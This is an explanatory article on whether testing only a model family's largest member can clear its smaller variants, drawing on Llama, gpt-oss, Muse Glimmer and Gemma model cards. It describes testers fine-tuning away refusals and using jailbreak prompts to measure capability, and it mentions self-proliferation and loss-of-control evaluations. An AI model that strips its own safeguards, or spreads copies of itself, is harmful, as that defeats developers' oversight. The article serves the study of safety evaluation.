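# Testing only the largest model in a family and extending the safety result to its smaller variants

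## What does it mean to clear a model family by testing its largest member?

In September 2024 Meta released two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, with a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety testing. Meta relies in the card on cyberattack tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than a hundred times larger, and extends the result to the small models because they are less capable.

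Some developers test only the largest model in a family for dangerous capabilities and count the other variants as covered. A model family is a group of models released under one name, usually in different sizes. A variant is any member that differs from the others in size, training, compression or the inputs it accepts. If the largest model falls below the developer's danger thresholds, it is cleared, and the developer extends that clearance to the whole family. This saves a great deal of work, but whether it is sound in a given case depends on how the smaller models were made and what the tests measure.

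### Parameters, sizes and how small variants are made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training repeatedly adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called weights, until the network produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts weights among a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model's size is its parameter count. In Meta's model names, "1B" stands for 1.23 billion parameters and "3B" for 3.21 billion.

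For some models, size depends on which parameters are counted. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of the two models released in August 2025 and 20.9 billion for the smaller, a ratio of more than five to one. But both models route each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. The parameters in use at any one moment number 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion, a much narrower gap.

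Larger models generally score higher than smaller ones trained in similar ways. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, Meta reports 49.3% for the 1B model, 63.4% for the 3B and 69.4% for an 8B model of the previous generation. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 3B and the 8B tie at 32.8%, though both scores are so close to guessing that the tie is weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

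Developers release small models alongside better large ones mostly because the small ones run on less powerful hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16, which many ordinary computers have. Meta built Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for phones and similar devices, and measured them on an Android handset, where the 1B model produced about 19 tokens (word fragments) a second and the 3B about 8. Small models take less computing to train as well, and OpenAI used almost ten times fewer chip-hours for the 20b than for the 120b. Small size also helps a model spread. The model-hosting site Hugging Face has counted about 1.46 million downloads of Llama 3.2 1B in a single month.

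A small variant may differ from the large one in more than size, because developers produce and alter models in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra data, for instance to strengthen it in one field or change which requests it refuses. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Meta trained its 1B and 3B models partly this way, using the outputs of its 8B and 70B models. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory and runs faster, usually with some loss of quality. One of Meta's quantized versions of the 1B model is less than half the size of the original file, runs 2.6 times as fast on the phone, and scores two points lower on MMLU.

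### Open weights and mistakes that stay made

All the models named so far have open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights capture what a model has learned, so anyone who has them can reuse and adapt the model without asking the developer. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet.

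Whether a model's weights are open matters most when a clearance turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer clears a small model, and six months later someone shows that it gives real help with growing a dangerous pathogen. If the model is closed, the developer can add a filter, suspend accounts or switch the model off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them once the weights are released. Hosting sites can still take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never undo the release.

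Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open models take serious computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They add that unskilled people do not need to modify a model themselves, because a capable team can strip its safeguards and publish the result. Together, these points suggest that a wrongly cleared small variant could be worse than an equally capable large one, since far more people own a machine that can run it. Small models are also the easiest to use undetected, and developers are least inclined to test them.

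### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most take one of three forms.

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, including details not available online, and to make up three questions about each one, involving an experiment that had gone wrong. This produced 52 procedures. Twelve experts then took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as the threshold for the models. Every model it tested scored lower. A question set like this measures what a model knows better than it measures whether a person could act on the answers.

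In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to choose its own steps to reach the goal. The standard examples come from capture-the-flag hacking competitions, where contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI used over a hundred of these challenges, along with a "cyber range", a simulated computer network on which the model has to carry out an entire operation.

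The third form is the uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, perhaps with ordinary internet access, and researchers compare how well they do. Meta ran one on hacking with Llama 3.1 405B, looking at both skill and speed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a model assists. It argues that safety research should centre on uplift, because a model can produce alarming text without making anyone more dangerous, but concedes that uplift studies are methodologically demanding. They need human subjects, who adapt to the model as they go, which gives developers a reason not to repeat a study for each size in a family.

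(Developers also hire experts to probe a model by hand for weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. Zhang lists it beside automated tests and uplift trials as a main method.)

All of these can miss things. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk in testing does not mean the risk is low. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools or extra training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

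Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development. Google's equivalent term is "critical capability level". Bengio and colleagues describe such rules as if-then commitments, in which a company must take a specified action if its model has a specified capability. A single score is not enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats its marks on individual tests as indicative, and for gpt-oss an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the results of the most demanding tests and decided whether the model had reached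 a threshold.

### What a model can do and what it will do when asked

Thresholds concern capability, meaning what a model is able to do. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may contain a good deal of knowledge that ordinary users never see. If a tester asks how to culture a pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns about its refusal training but not whether it knows the answer.

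Testers who want to measure capability therefore have to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI did this by training gpt-oss-120b further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, to produce what it calls a "helpful-only" model. With other companies' open models, it used jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to get around refusals. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, so Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning, regardless of what the released version refuses. OpenAI therefore also trained one version of the 120b on expert biology data and another on hacking challenges. It concluded that even these versions stayed below High.

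That is a fairly demanding test of one model, but it gives no information about how reliably the 20b model refuses. OpenAI ran its refusal tests on both sizes separately. A smaller model could easily have less knowledge than a larger one and also be easier to prompt into revealing it.

### The inference, and the one direction in which it runs

With these terms in place the practice comes down to a short argument:

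1. The developer tested the largest model in the family, and it fell below the threshold.
2. The smaller variants are less capable than the largest.
3. Therefore the smaller variants are below the threshold too.

Writing $C$ for capability in some dangerous field and $T$ for the threshold in that field, the claim is that

$$C(\text{small}) \le C(\text{large}) < T.$$

If the first two steps are true, the third must be too, but the first two have different kinds of support. The first is a measurement, with the usual weaknesses of such measurements. The second is the upper-bound assumption that no smaller variant is more dangerous than the largest one tested. Developers generally assume this from size and general ability without measuring it in the relevant field. The assumption has to hold separately for biology and for hacking, both before and after someone else fine-tunes the models.

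The argument also works in only one direction. Suppose the threshold is 50 on an imaginary scale. If the largest model scores 40 and the upper-bound assumption holds, every smaller variant scores 40 or less and is below the threshold. If the largest scores 70, the smaller ones may score anything up to 70. A variant could be at 65, over the threshold, or at 15, well under it, and the large model's result would be the same. The developer then has to test the smaller variant or treat it as dangerous and give it the same protections as the large one. The second option is expensive but possible for a closed model, and mostly unavailable for an open one because filters, monitoring and account checks do not travel with the downloaded file.

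One good test of a small variant can overturn the clearance. Under the upper-bound assumption, if a small variant scores 55, the largest model must be able to score at least 55. If the developer measured the largest model at 40, either that test failed to bring out its full ability or the assumption is false for this family. In both cases, the result no longer justifies clearing the family. Further unalarming results from the largest model would not support the upper-bound assumption, however many there were.

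The argument works in only one direction, which matters more as flagship models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would assist moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction, and the company warned that clear rule-outs at the next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible. Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than showing that a model is above the threshold, but it does not clear the model. If a family's largest member gets that result, the first step of the argument is missing, and the smaller variants need their own evidence.

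## What do the Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma documents say?

Developers who judge a whole family safe by testing its largest model usually publish some test results for that model. Some justify in a sentence the assumption that the largest model's risk is an upper bound for the smaller ones, one states it as a general rule, and several leave it out. A developer that leaves it out may still have run tests that it didn't publish.

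### Llama 3.2 and the tests behind it

In the Llama 3.2 card, Meta extends earlier test results to the 1B and 3B models in two areas. For chemical and biological weapons, it has "determined" that uplift testing of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B also applies to the small models. For cyberattacks, it only "broadly" believes that the testing of the 405B applies. Meta's reason in both cases is that the 1B and 3B are smaller and less capable, and it does not explain why it is more confident about weapons than about cyberattacks.

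The benchmark results in the card give some support for calling the small models "less capable", but they compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, not with the 70B or 405B. None of the benchmarks measures hacking or weapons-related biology. This gap hardly matters for the 1B model, which scores 25.7% on BFCL, a test of calling software tools correctly, which any hacking agent needs to do. The 8B scores 67.1%, but the 3B nearly matches it at 67.0%. This suggests that size predicts ability less reliably for some skills than for others, though it doesn't make the 3B a plausible rival to the 405B.

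Meta does not claim that everything carries over. It warns in the same card that systems using smaller models will have a different "alignment profile" from larger ones, and a different trade-off between safety and helpfulness. It leaves developers to make sure that their own systems are safe enough. So Meta extends its findings about capability to the small models, but not its findings about how safely a model behaves. (It also describes child-safety testing by experts, without specifying which sizes they tested.)

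Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes the Llama 3.1 tests. In the weapons study, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some pairs had no formal training in relevant fields and others had a moderate amount. The control pairs could use only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a collection of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans on criteria including scientific accuracy and probability of success. Grattafiori and colleagues found no significant uplift, either overall or when they analysed the 70B and the 405B separately.

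The hacking study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Meta also tested whether the 70B and 405B models could carry out a ransomware attack without human help. Each model could issue commands on a computer with hacking tools and had a vulnerable machine to attack. Both were good at finding open ports and network services, but neither broke into the target, in 20 runs for the 70B and 23 for the 405B.

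These results make it unlikely that a 1B model of the same generation would help an attacker much, mainly because a model hundreds of times larger helped so little. They are much weaker evidence for the upper-bound assumption. If neither the 70B nor the 405B measurably helps, we cannot tell from the study which is more useful to an attacker. A non-significant result is also compatible with a real effect that was too small for the study to detect. Every volunteer in the hacking study used the model second, so practice may have helped them and tiredness may have hurt them, and the design does not allow either effect to be separated from the model's contribution.

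Meta became less specific in its later Llama cards about which models it tested. The card for Llama 3.3, a single 70B model from December 2024, describes the weapons and hacking studies as tests of the Llama 3 family and no longer gives the sizes. Someone who reads only that card can't tell that the volunteers in the hacking study used the 405B model. In April 2025 Meta released two open Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with about 109 and 400 billion parameters. It reports new evaluations of Llama 4 in chemistry, biology and hacking, and concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. It gives no scores and does not specify whether it ran every test on both models, so it is unclear whether it extended any result from one to the other.

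### Muse Glimmer: one domain measured, two inferred

On August 10, 2026, Meta returned to small open models with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip. Meta trained it on the outputs of a much larger teacher model, according to The Indian Express's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). The teacher was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had not released.

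Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework sets out its rules for evaluating and releasing powerful models. Muse Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card on the download page for the compressed versions. Here the upper-bound assumption is used to exclude the smaller model from the framework's definition, as well as to extend test results to it. Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" risk in three domains. Its preparedness team measured chemical and biological risk on Muse Glimmer itself. The team marked the ratings for cyber and loss of control (the risk of a model escaping human direction) as "inferred", because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings.

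The "inferred" label is an improvement on the Llama cards because readers can see which ratings are based on a test of this model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* documents the evaluation of the larger model, from which the other ratings are inferred, and covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

The weak point is the comparison between the two models. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta compares the model with Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on more than twenty benchmarks, but doesn't include Muse Spark's scores. Meta therefore asserts that Muse Glimmer is "broadly weaker" without showing it, and "broadly" leaves room for exceptions. Meta built Muse Glimmer for autonomous tasks, with multi-step planning, tool use and recovery from failed steps, and reports that it solves 76.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those skills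 are the closest to hacking and loss of control, the two domains that Meta inferred instead of measuring, which makes the choice of domains a little awkward. Muse Spark may well be far ahead on all of these skills, in which case the inference is sound, but readers can't check this from the card.

Meta did publish scores on chemistry and biology tests. Three of the tests cover molecular biology (MBCT), human pathogens (HPCT) and virology troubleshooting (VCT). WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and ProtocolQA covers errors in laboratory procedures. For context, Meta added Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

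| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 58.9% | 50.6% | 45.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 59.6% | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 48.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 69.1% |

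Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and strictly less capable than larger open-weight models, so its release is unlikely to enable new threats. The scores are consistent with this, since the much larger Kimi K3 leads in every row. But the lead ranges from 17.4 points on molecular biology to 1.7 on ProtocolQA, and Meta gives no margins of error. A small model can evidently come close to a much larger one on some biology tests while falling far behind on others, which is a good reason to test small models on biology directly.

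A comparison with models that people can already download shows whether the release adds much to what an attacker has, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model can do regardless of the alternatives. Meta assessed the latter with further tests on the obstacles that limit real attackers. It again rated the risk moderate or lower, but did not give scores in the card.

Meta does not specify whether it ran the chemistry and biology tests on the full or the compressed version, so the result for one is being extended to the other. It reports that compressing the weights to about four bits reduces accuracy by between 0.2% and 1.0%, averaged over 15 common benchmarks. Because these losses are small and compression usually removes ability, it probably matters little which version was tested.

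### gpt-oss: the written findings concern the 120b

The gpt-oss models are the simplest example of the practice, because OpenAI released both on the same day and described them in one card. OpenAI ran its capability evaluations on gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, and found that the standard version did not reach its indicative thresholds for High in biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, or AI self-improvement (helping to build better AI). SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also evaluated the 120b. OpenAI does not mention gpt-oss-20b in its written findings on biology and hacking, and it does not state that the 120b results cover the smaller model.

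*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI researchers, comes closest to giving an explanation. It focuses on the 120b because that model is "more capable", and calls it "gpt-oss" for simplicity. Its conclusions that gpt-oss stays below OpenAI's closed model o3 and adds little to the biological capabilities of existing open models therefore apply only to the 120b. A reader who knows only the abstract would reasonably take them to cover both models.

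The card still gives some evidence that OpenAI tested the 20b for dangerous capabilities. In the PDF version, OpenAI adds that performance results describe the default versions of both models "except where otherwise noted". On self-improvement, it reports that "the gpt-oss models", in the plural, do no better than o3 and o4-mini. That category includes SWE-bench Verified, and the card's general results give scores on it for both sizes, though OpenAI used a somewhat different set-up there. OpenAI's short summary of the card, dated August 5, 2025, introduces both models but reports capability findings only for the 120b. So OpenAI gives no written finding that the 20b is below High in biology or hacking, and its wording doesn't make clear what it measured.

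Three outside reviewers, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, gave OpenAI 22 recommendations on its adversarial fine-tuning method, and OpenAI adopted 11. None of the recommendations OpenAI describes, adopted or declined, concerns the smaller model.

Unlike Meta with Muse Glimmer, OpenAI published general results for both models side by side, so readers can check whether the 120b is more capable. It usually is, but the gap varies widely. With both models at their highest reasoning effort, the 120b answers 80.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and the 20b answers 71.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of recalling facts without browsing, the scores are 16.8% and 6.7%, and on the hard part of a health benchmark they are 30.0% and 10.8%. OpenAI attributes the 20b's weaker results on knowledge to its smaller size.

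The gap is much smaller in coding and mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, the 120b scores 62.4% and the 20b 60.7%, and at medium effort the 20b is slightly ahead, at 53.2% to 52.6%. The 20b also scores slightly higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition when both models can use tools, at 98.7% to 97.9%. These differences are too small to show that the 20b is better, but they do show that the 120b is not "more capable" to the same degree in every field.

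This affects how strongly the 120b's result counts as evidence about the 20b. The two sizes may be close in hacking ability, since hacking depends heavily on coding and tool use. But the 120b fell far short of the High threshold. No model that OpenAI tested could complete any of the five simulated network attacks, even with hints, so a 20b that matched or slightly beat the 120b would very probably still be below High.

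OpenAI found the 120b strongest in biology. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs (63%), but none reached the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert. Because the 120b already beats most experts on one test, there is less room for error, and clearing the 20b depends more on its being weaker than the 120b. Its low scores on factual knowledge suggest that it is. Testing the 20b directly on the same biology questions would give better evidence and take little effort, because the question sets already exist.

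Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach High if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace.

### Gemma: from testing the 27B to a general rule

Google's Gemma models are open-weight relatives of its closed Gemini models. Wallace and colleagues cite the original Gemma report and the Llama 3 paper as examples of estimating possible harms by measuring how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They object that attackers can alter the weights. This is a fair criticism of refusal tests, but they overlook the uplift studies that Meta ran for Llama 3.

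Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 in sizes of 2B, 9B and 27B. The model card covers all three sizes but gives dangerous-capability results only for the 27B. That model solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set of hacking exercises, 1 of 13 in Google's own set, and none of 13 harder ones based on Hack the Box, a training site for security professionals. It passed 1 of 10 challenges on self-proliferation, which means acquiring resources and spreading copies of itself. Google also measured how well it could persuade people, for example to click a link or donate money. Google does not explain in the card what these results imply for the 2B and 9B, so a reader who applies them to the smaller models has to assume that the 27B's capabilities are an upper bound.

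A year later, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) stated that assumption as a heuristic the Gemma Team would follow: a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. The team therefore ran a reduced set of evaluations for Gemma 3, which comes in sizes from 1B to 27B, and kept in-depth dangerous-capability testing for models that might pose a heightened risk. None of the other documents states this reasoning as a general policy, and by saying "often" the team concedes that the heuristic can fail. But the team does not name the more capable model that provides the assurance for Gemma 3 when it states the rule. Without that name, nobody outside Google can look up the model's tests or judge how it compares with Gemma 3.

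The team also made an exception to its rule because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. The team used closed-ended questions to test the model's knowledge of biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards, and judged that knowledge to be low. The exception is sensible, because a gain in one field is a reason to test that field again, whatever a larger model scored. The report doesn't give the scores or the model sizes tested.

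Gemma 3n, a version for phones and other small devices, came out later in 2025. In its model card, Google describes tests for child safety, harmful content and representational harms, such as stereotyping. Google reports no dangerous-capability results there and does not claim that another model's results apply to Gemma 3n. It may have relied on the same heuristic or run tests that it did not report.

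In Meta's comparison, Gemma 4 31B scored higher than both Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6 27B on four of the six chemistry and biology tests. By this competitor's measurements, it is one of the stronger small open models in this field. The comparison does not show what Google tested before release, and it does not cover the smaller Gemma 4 variants or hacking.

The table below compares the statements. "Unsaid" means that the developer does not state in the document that one model's result covers another.

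| Release | Model behind the reported finding | Domains | Extension to other variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (2024) | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B for weapons; 405B for hacking | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | Asserted because the small models are "less capable" |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | "Llama 3 family", with no sizes | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | Unsaid; Meta refers to the family as a whole |
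| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | "Llama 4", with no sizes for each test | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | Unsaid, and perhaps unnecessary |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | Muse Glimmer for chemistry and biology; Muse Spark 1.0 for the rest | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Argued briefly and labelled "inferred", with no scores comparing the two models |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking; "the gpt-oss models" for self-improvement | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Unsaid; Wallace and colleagues focus on the 120b as "more capable" |
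| Google, Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 2 27B | Cyber, self-proliferation, persuasion | Unsaid |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | "Gemma 3 models", with no sizes | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Stated as a general heuristic, with no larger model named |
| Google, Gemma 3n (2025) | No dangerous-capability results | None | Unsaid |
| Meta, outside test of Gemma 4 (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | Chemical and biological | Unsaid |

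## Why would the largest model set an upper bound?

The release documents rarely offer more than a phrase such as "less capable" to justify testing only the largest model. The full argument for the practice is stronger than that phrase suggests.

The argument starts from the observation that larger models generally outperform smaller ones trained in a similar way. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a search for exceptions. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes within four open-weight families, including Gemma 3, on questions about images. They divided standard benchmarks into narrow subtasks, such as organic chemistry or finding the missing piece of a picture, and looked for subtasks where a smaller model beat a larger one by at least five questions. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model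 had such a lead over the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

Thorough testing is also slow and expensive. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking, they assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. They assembled 264 hacking challenges for training, and had another model plant errors in published laboratory procedures so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model in their comparison the same way. Uplift studies are also expensive to repeat, because each model size would need a new group of participants.

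OpenAI could reuse the data and challenges it built for the 120b on the 20b, though, and the smaller model takes less computing to train. So cost is a good reason not to repeat an uplift study for every size, a weaker reason not to repeat the fine-tuning, and hardly a reason to skip an automated question set.

Finally, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide where testing is most likely to find danger. If the largest model is the most capable, it is also the closest to the threshold. Splitting the budget evenly across five sizes could make the family less safe, because testers would put too little effort into the largest model and end up with five scores that are all well below what the models can do.

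### The claim and its two conditions

To check the argument, we need to state it more exactly. Let $C(m, d)$ be the most that an attacker of the kind the developer worries about could get model $m$ to do in domain $d$, such as biology or hacking. As before, the developer can clear a small variant only if $C(\text{small}, d)$ is below the threshold $T$.

No test measures $C$ directly. A test gives a score, $S(m, d)$, which depends on the model and on how hard the testers tried. A low score for the largest model clears the small one only if two conditions hold:

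1. The largest model's score is close to its true capability, so $S(\text{large}, d) \approx C(\text{large}, d)$.
2. The small variant is no more capable in that domain, so $C(\text{small}, d) \le C(\text{large}, d)$.

Condition 2 is the upper-bound assumption, stated for one domain at a time. Neither condition has to hold perfectly. Suppose the testers missed at most $e$ points of the large model's ability, and the small model is at most $r$ points ahead of the large one. Then

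$$C(\text{small}, d) \le C(\text{large}, d) + r \le S(\text{large}, d) + e + r,$$

and the clearance is sound as long as the right-hand side is below $T$. Take a threshold of 50, with $e = 8$ and $r = 5$. If the large model scores 30, the small one can be no higher than 43, and the developer can clear it even though it might be slightly ahead of its larger sibling. If the large model scores 40, the ceiling is 53 and the clearance fails. The same small reversal can therefore be harmless in a weak family and dangerous in a strong one.

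Condition 1 depends on elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra compute as a motivated bad actor would use. The paper leaves open how much effort testers should make, because there is always some further way to improve a score.

Without that effort, a score can be badly wrong. On one set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained away its refusals and gave it more practice in biology, it beat their human expert baseline of about 20%. They seem to have come fairly close to the model's limit. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve its biology scores, and none of their additional methods raised its hacking scores by more than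 four percentage points. But they warn that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have raised the scores further.

Condition 2 needs the two models to be alike in everything but size:

- They need similar training data. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store in total, but not what it stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate of about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate gpt-oss-20b could hold about five gigabytes of facts, which is thousands of textbooks' worth. A small model trained mostly on virology could know more virology than a much larger generalist.
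- They need similar post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to reason, use tools and refuse some requests. If only the small model gets extra practice at hacking, its size says less about how well it hacks.
- They need the same tools and inputs. A small model that can read photographs of an experiment may be more useful in a laboratory than a large one that reads only text.
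- They need equal elicitation, and attackers may not provide it. Someone with an ordinary computer can experiment with a 20b model every evening but can't load the 120b at all. For that person the small model may be the more capable of the two in practice, unless they rent a bigger machine.

### How gpt-oss fits the assumption

The gpt-oss models meet these requirements unusually well. OpenAI describes the same training data and post-training method for both. Both accept only text and can use the same kinds of tools. Most of the difference between them should therefore come from their size and the amount of computing used to train each.

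OpenAI reports 19 benchmark results for each model, counting some tests twice because it ran them with and without tools. It gives each result at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. That makes 57 comparisons at equal effort, and the 20b is ahead only in the two already mentioned, AIME 2025 with tools at high effort and SWE-bench Verified at medium effort.

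The 20b's two leads are probably noise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so its lead of 0.8 points there is about a quarter of one problem, averaged over repeated attempts. Its lead of 0.6 points on SWE-bench is about three problems out of roughly 500. If the two models were equally good at these tests, the 20b should lead about half the time, but the 120b leads in 13 of the 15 AIME and SWE-bench results. The 120b is probably better in the other two as well, by a margin that becomes small at high effort.

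The margin is much wider on other tests. The table shows selected results at high effort, except for SimpleQA and PersonQA, where OpenAI does not specify the effort.

| Test | What it measures | 120b | 20b | Lead of the 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts, no browsing | 16.8% | 6.7% | 10.1 |
| PersonQA | Facts about people, no browsing | 29.8% | 15.5% | 14.3 |
| HealthBench | Realistic health conversations | 57.6% | 42.5% | 15.1 |
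| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Graduate-level science | 80.1% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 90.0% | 85.3% | 4.7 |
| AIME 2025, no tools | Competition mathematics | 92.5% | 91.7% | 0.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9% | 98.7% | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 62.4% | 60.7% | 1.7 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 44.4% | 34.2% | 10.2 |
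| Tau-Bench Retail | Customer service with software tools | 67.8% | 54.8% | 13.0 |
| Tau-Bench Airline | Customer service with software tools | 49.2% | 38.0% | 11.2 |

The results at different effort levels show how much condition 2 depends on equal elicitation. With the 20b at high effort and the 120b at medium, the smaller model scores higher on 10 of the 19 results and ties on another. One step of effort matters more than a fivefold difference in size on the mathematics tests, SWE-bench and competitive programming, but it matters much less on tests of knowledge. On HealthBench, the 20b's best score is 42.5%, while the 120b scores 53.0% even at low effort. If a developer tested the large model at medium effort, the score would not set an upper bound on the small model's reasoning at high effort. OpenAI avoided this problem in its adversarial tests by using the highest setting.

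An independent comparison gives a different ranking. In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the 20b scored higher than the 120b on MMLU (69% to 66%) and on a set of science questions (87% to 82%), but much lower on financial reasoning (58% to 84%) and legal questions (70% to 87%). They conclude that the smaller model's leads are real and suggest that the larger model's design or training may be at fault.

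This is weak evidence. In Bi and colleagues' summary table, which averages their own results with published ones, the 20b leads on all ten tests, including the two that the 120b won easily. The 120b's score on a coding test is 71% in the table and 87% in the text. Both models also score below the MMLU results that OpenAI reports at low effort, the 120b by about 20 points and the 20b by about 11. Bi and colleagues generally limited answers to 2,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI's 20b used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME. That limit may or may not be the cause, but something in the set-up lowered the 120b's scores more than the 20b's. The most likely explanation for the MMLU result is that the test brought out less of the 120b's knowledge.

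### Is the bound firmer for knowledge?

The gpt-oss scores suggest that the 120b is a better guide to the 20b's factual knowledge than to its reasoning ability. This has some theoretical support, since a model can learn one general method for solving equations and apply it to any number of problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately.

Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions sorted by obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one real piece of their work. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The models came from 19 developers and had different training data, so the pattern isn't limited to models in the same family. Among models that use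 only some of their parameters at a time, the total count predicted recall better than the number in use. This may partly explain why the two gpt-oss models, which differ much more in total parameters than in parameters in use, score far apart on facts but close together in mathematics.

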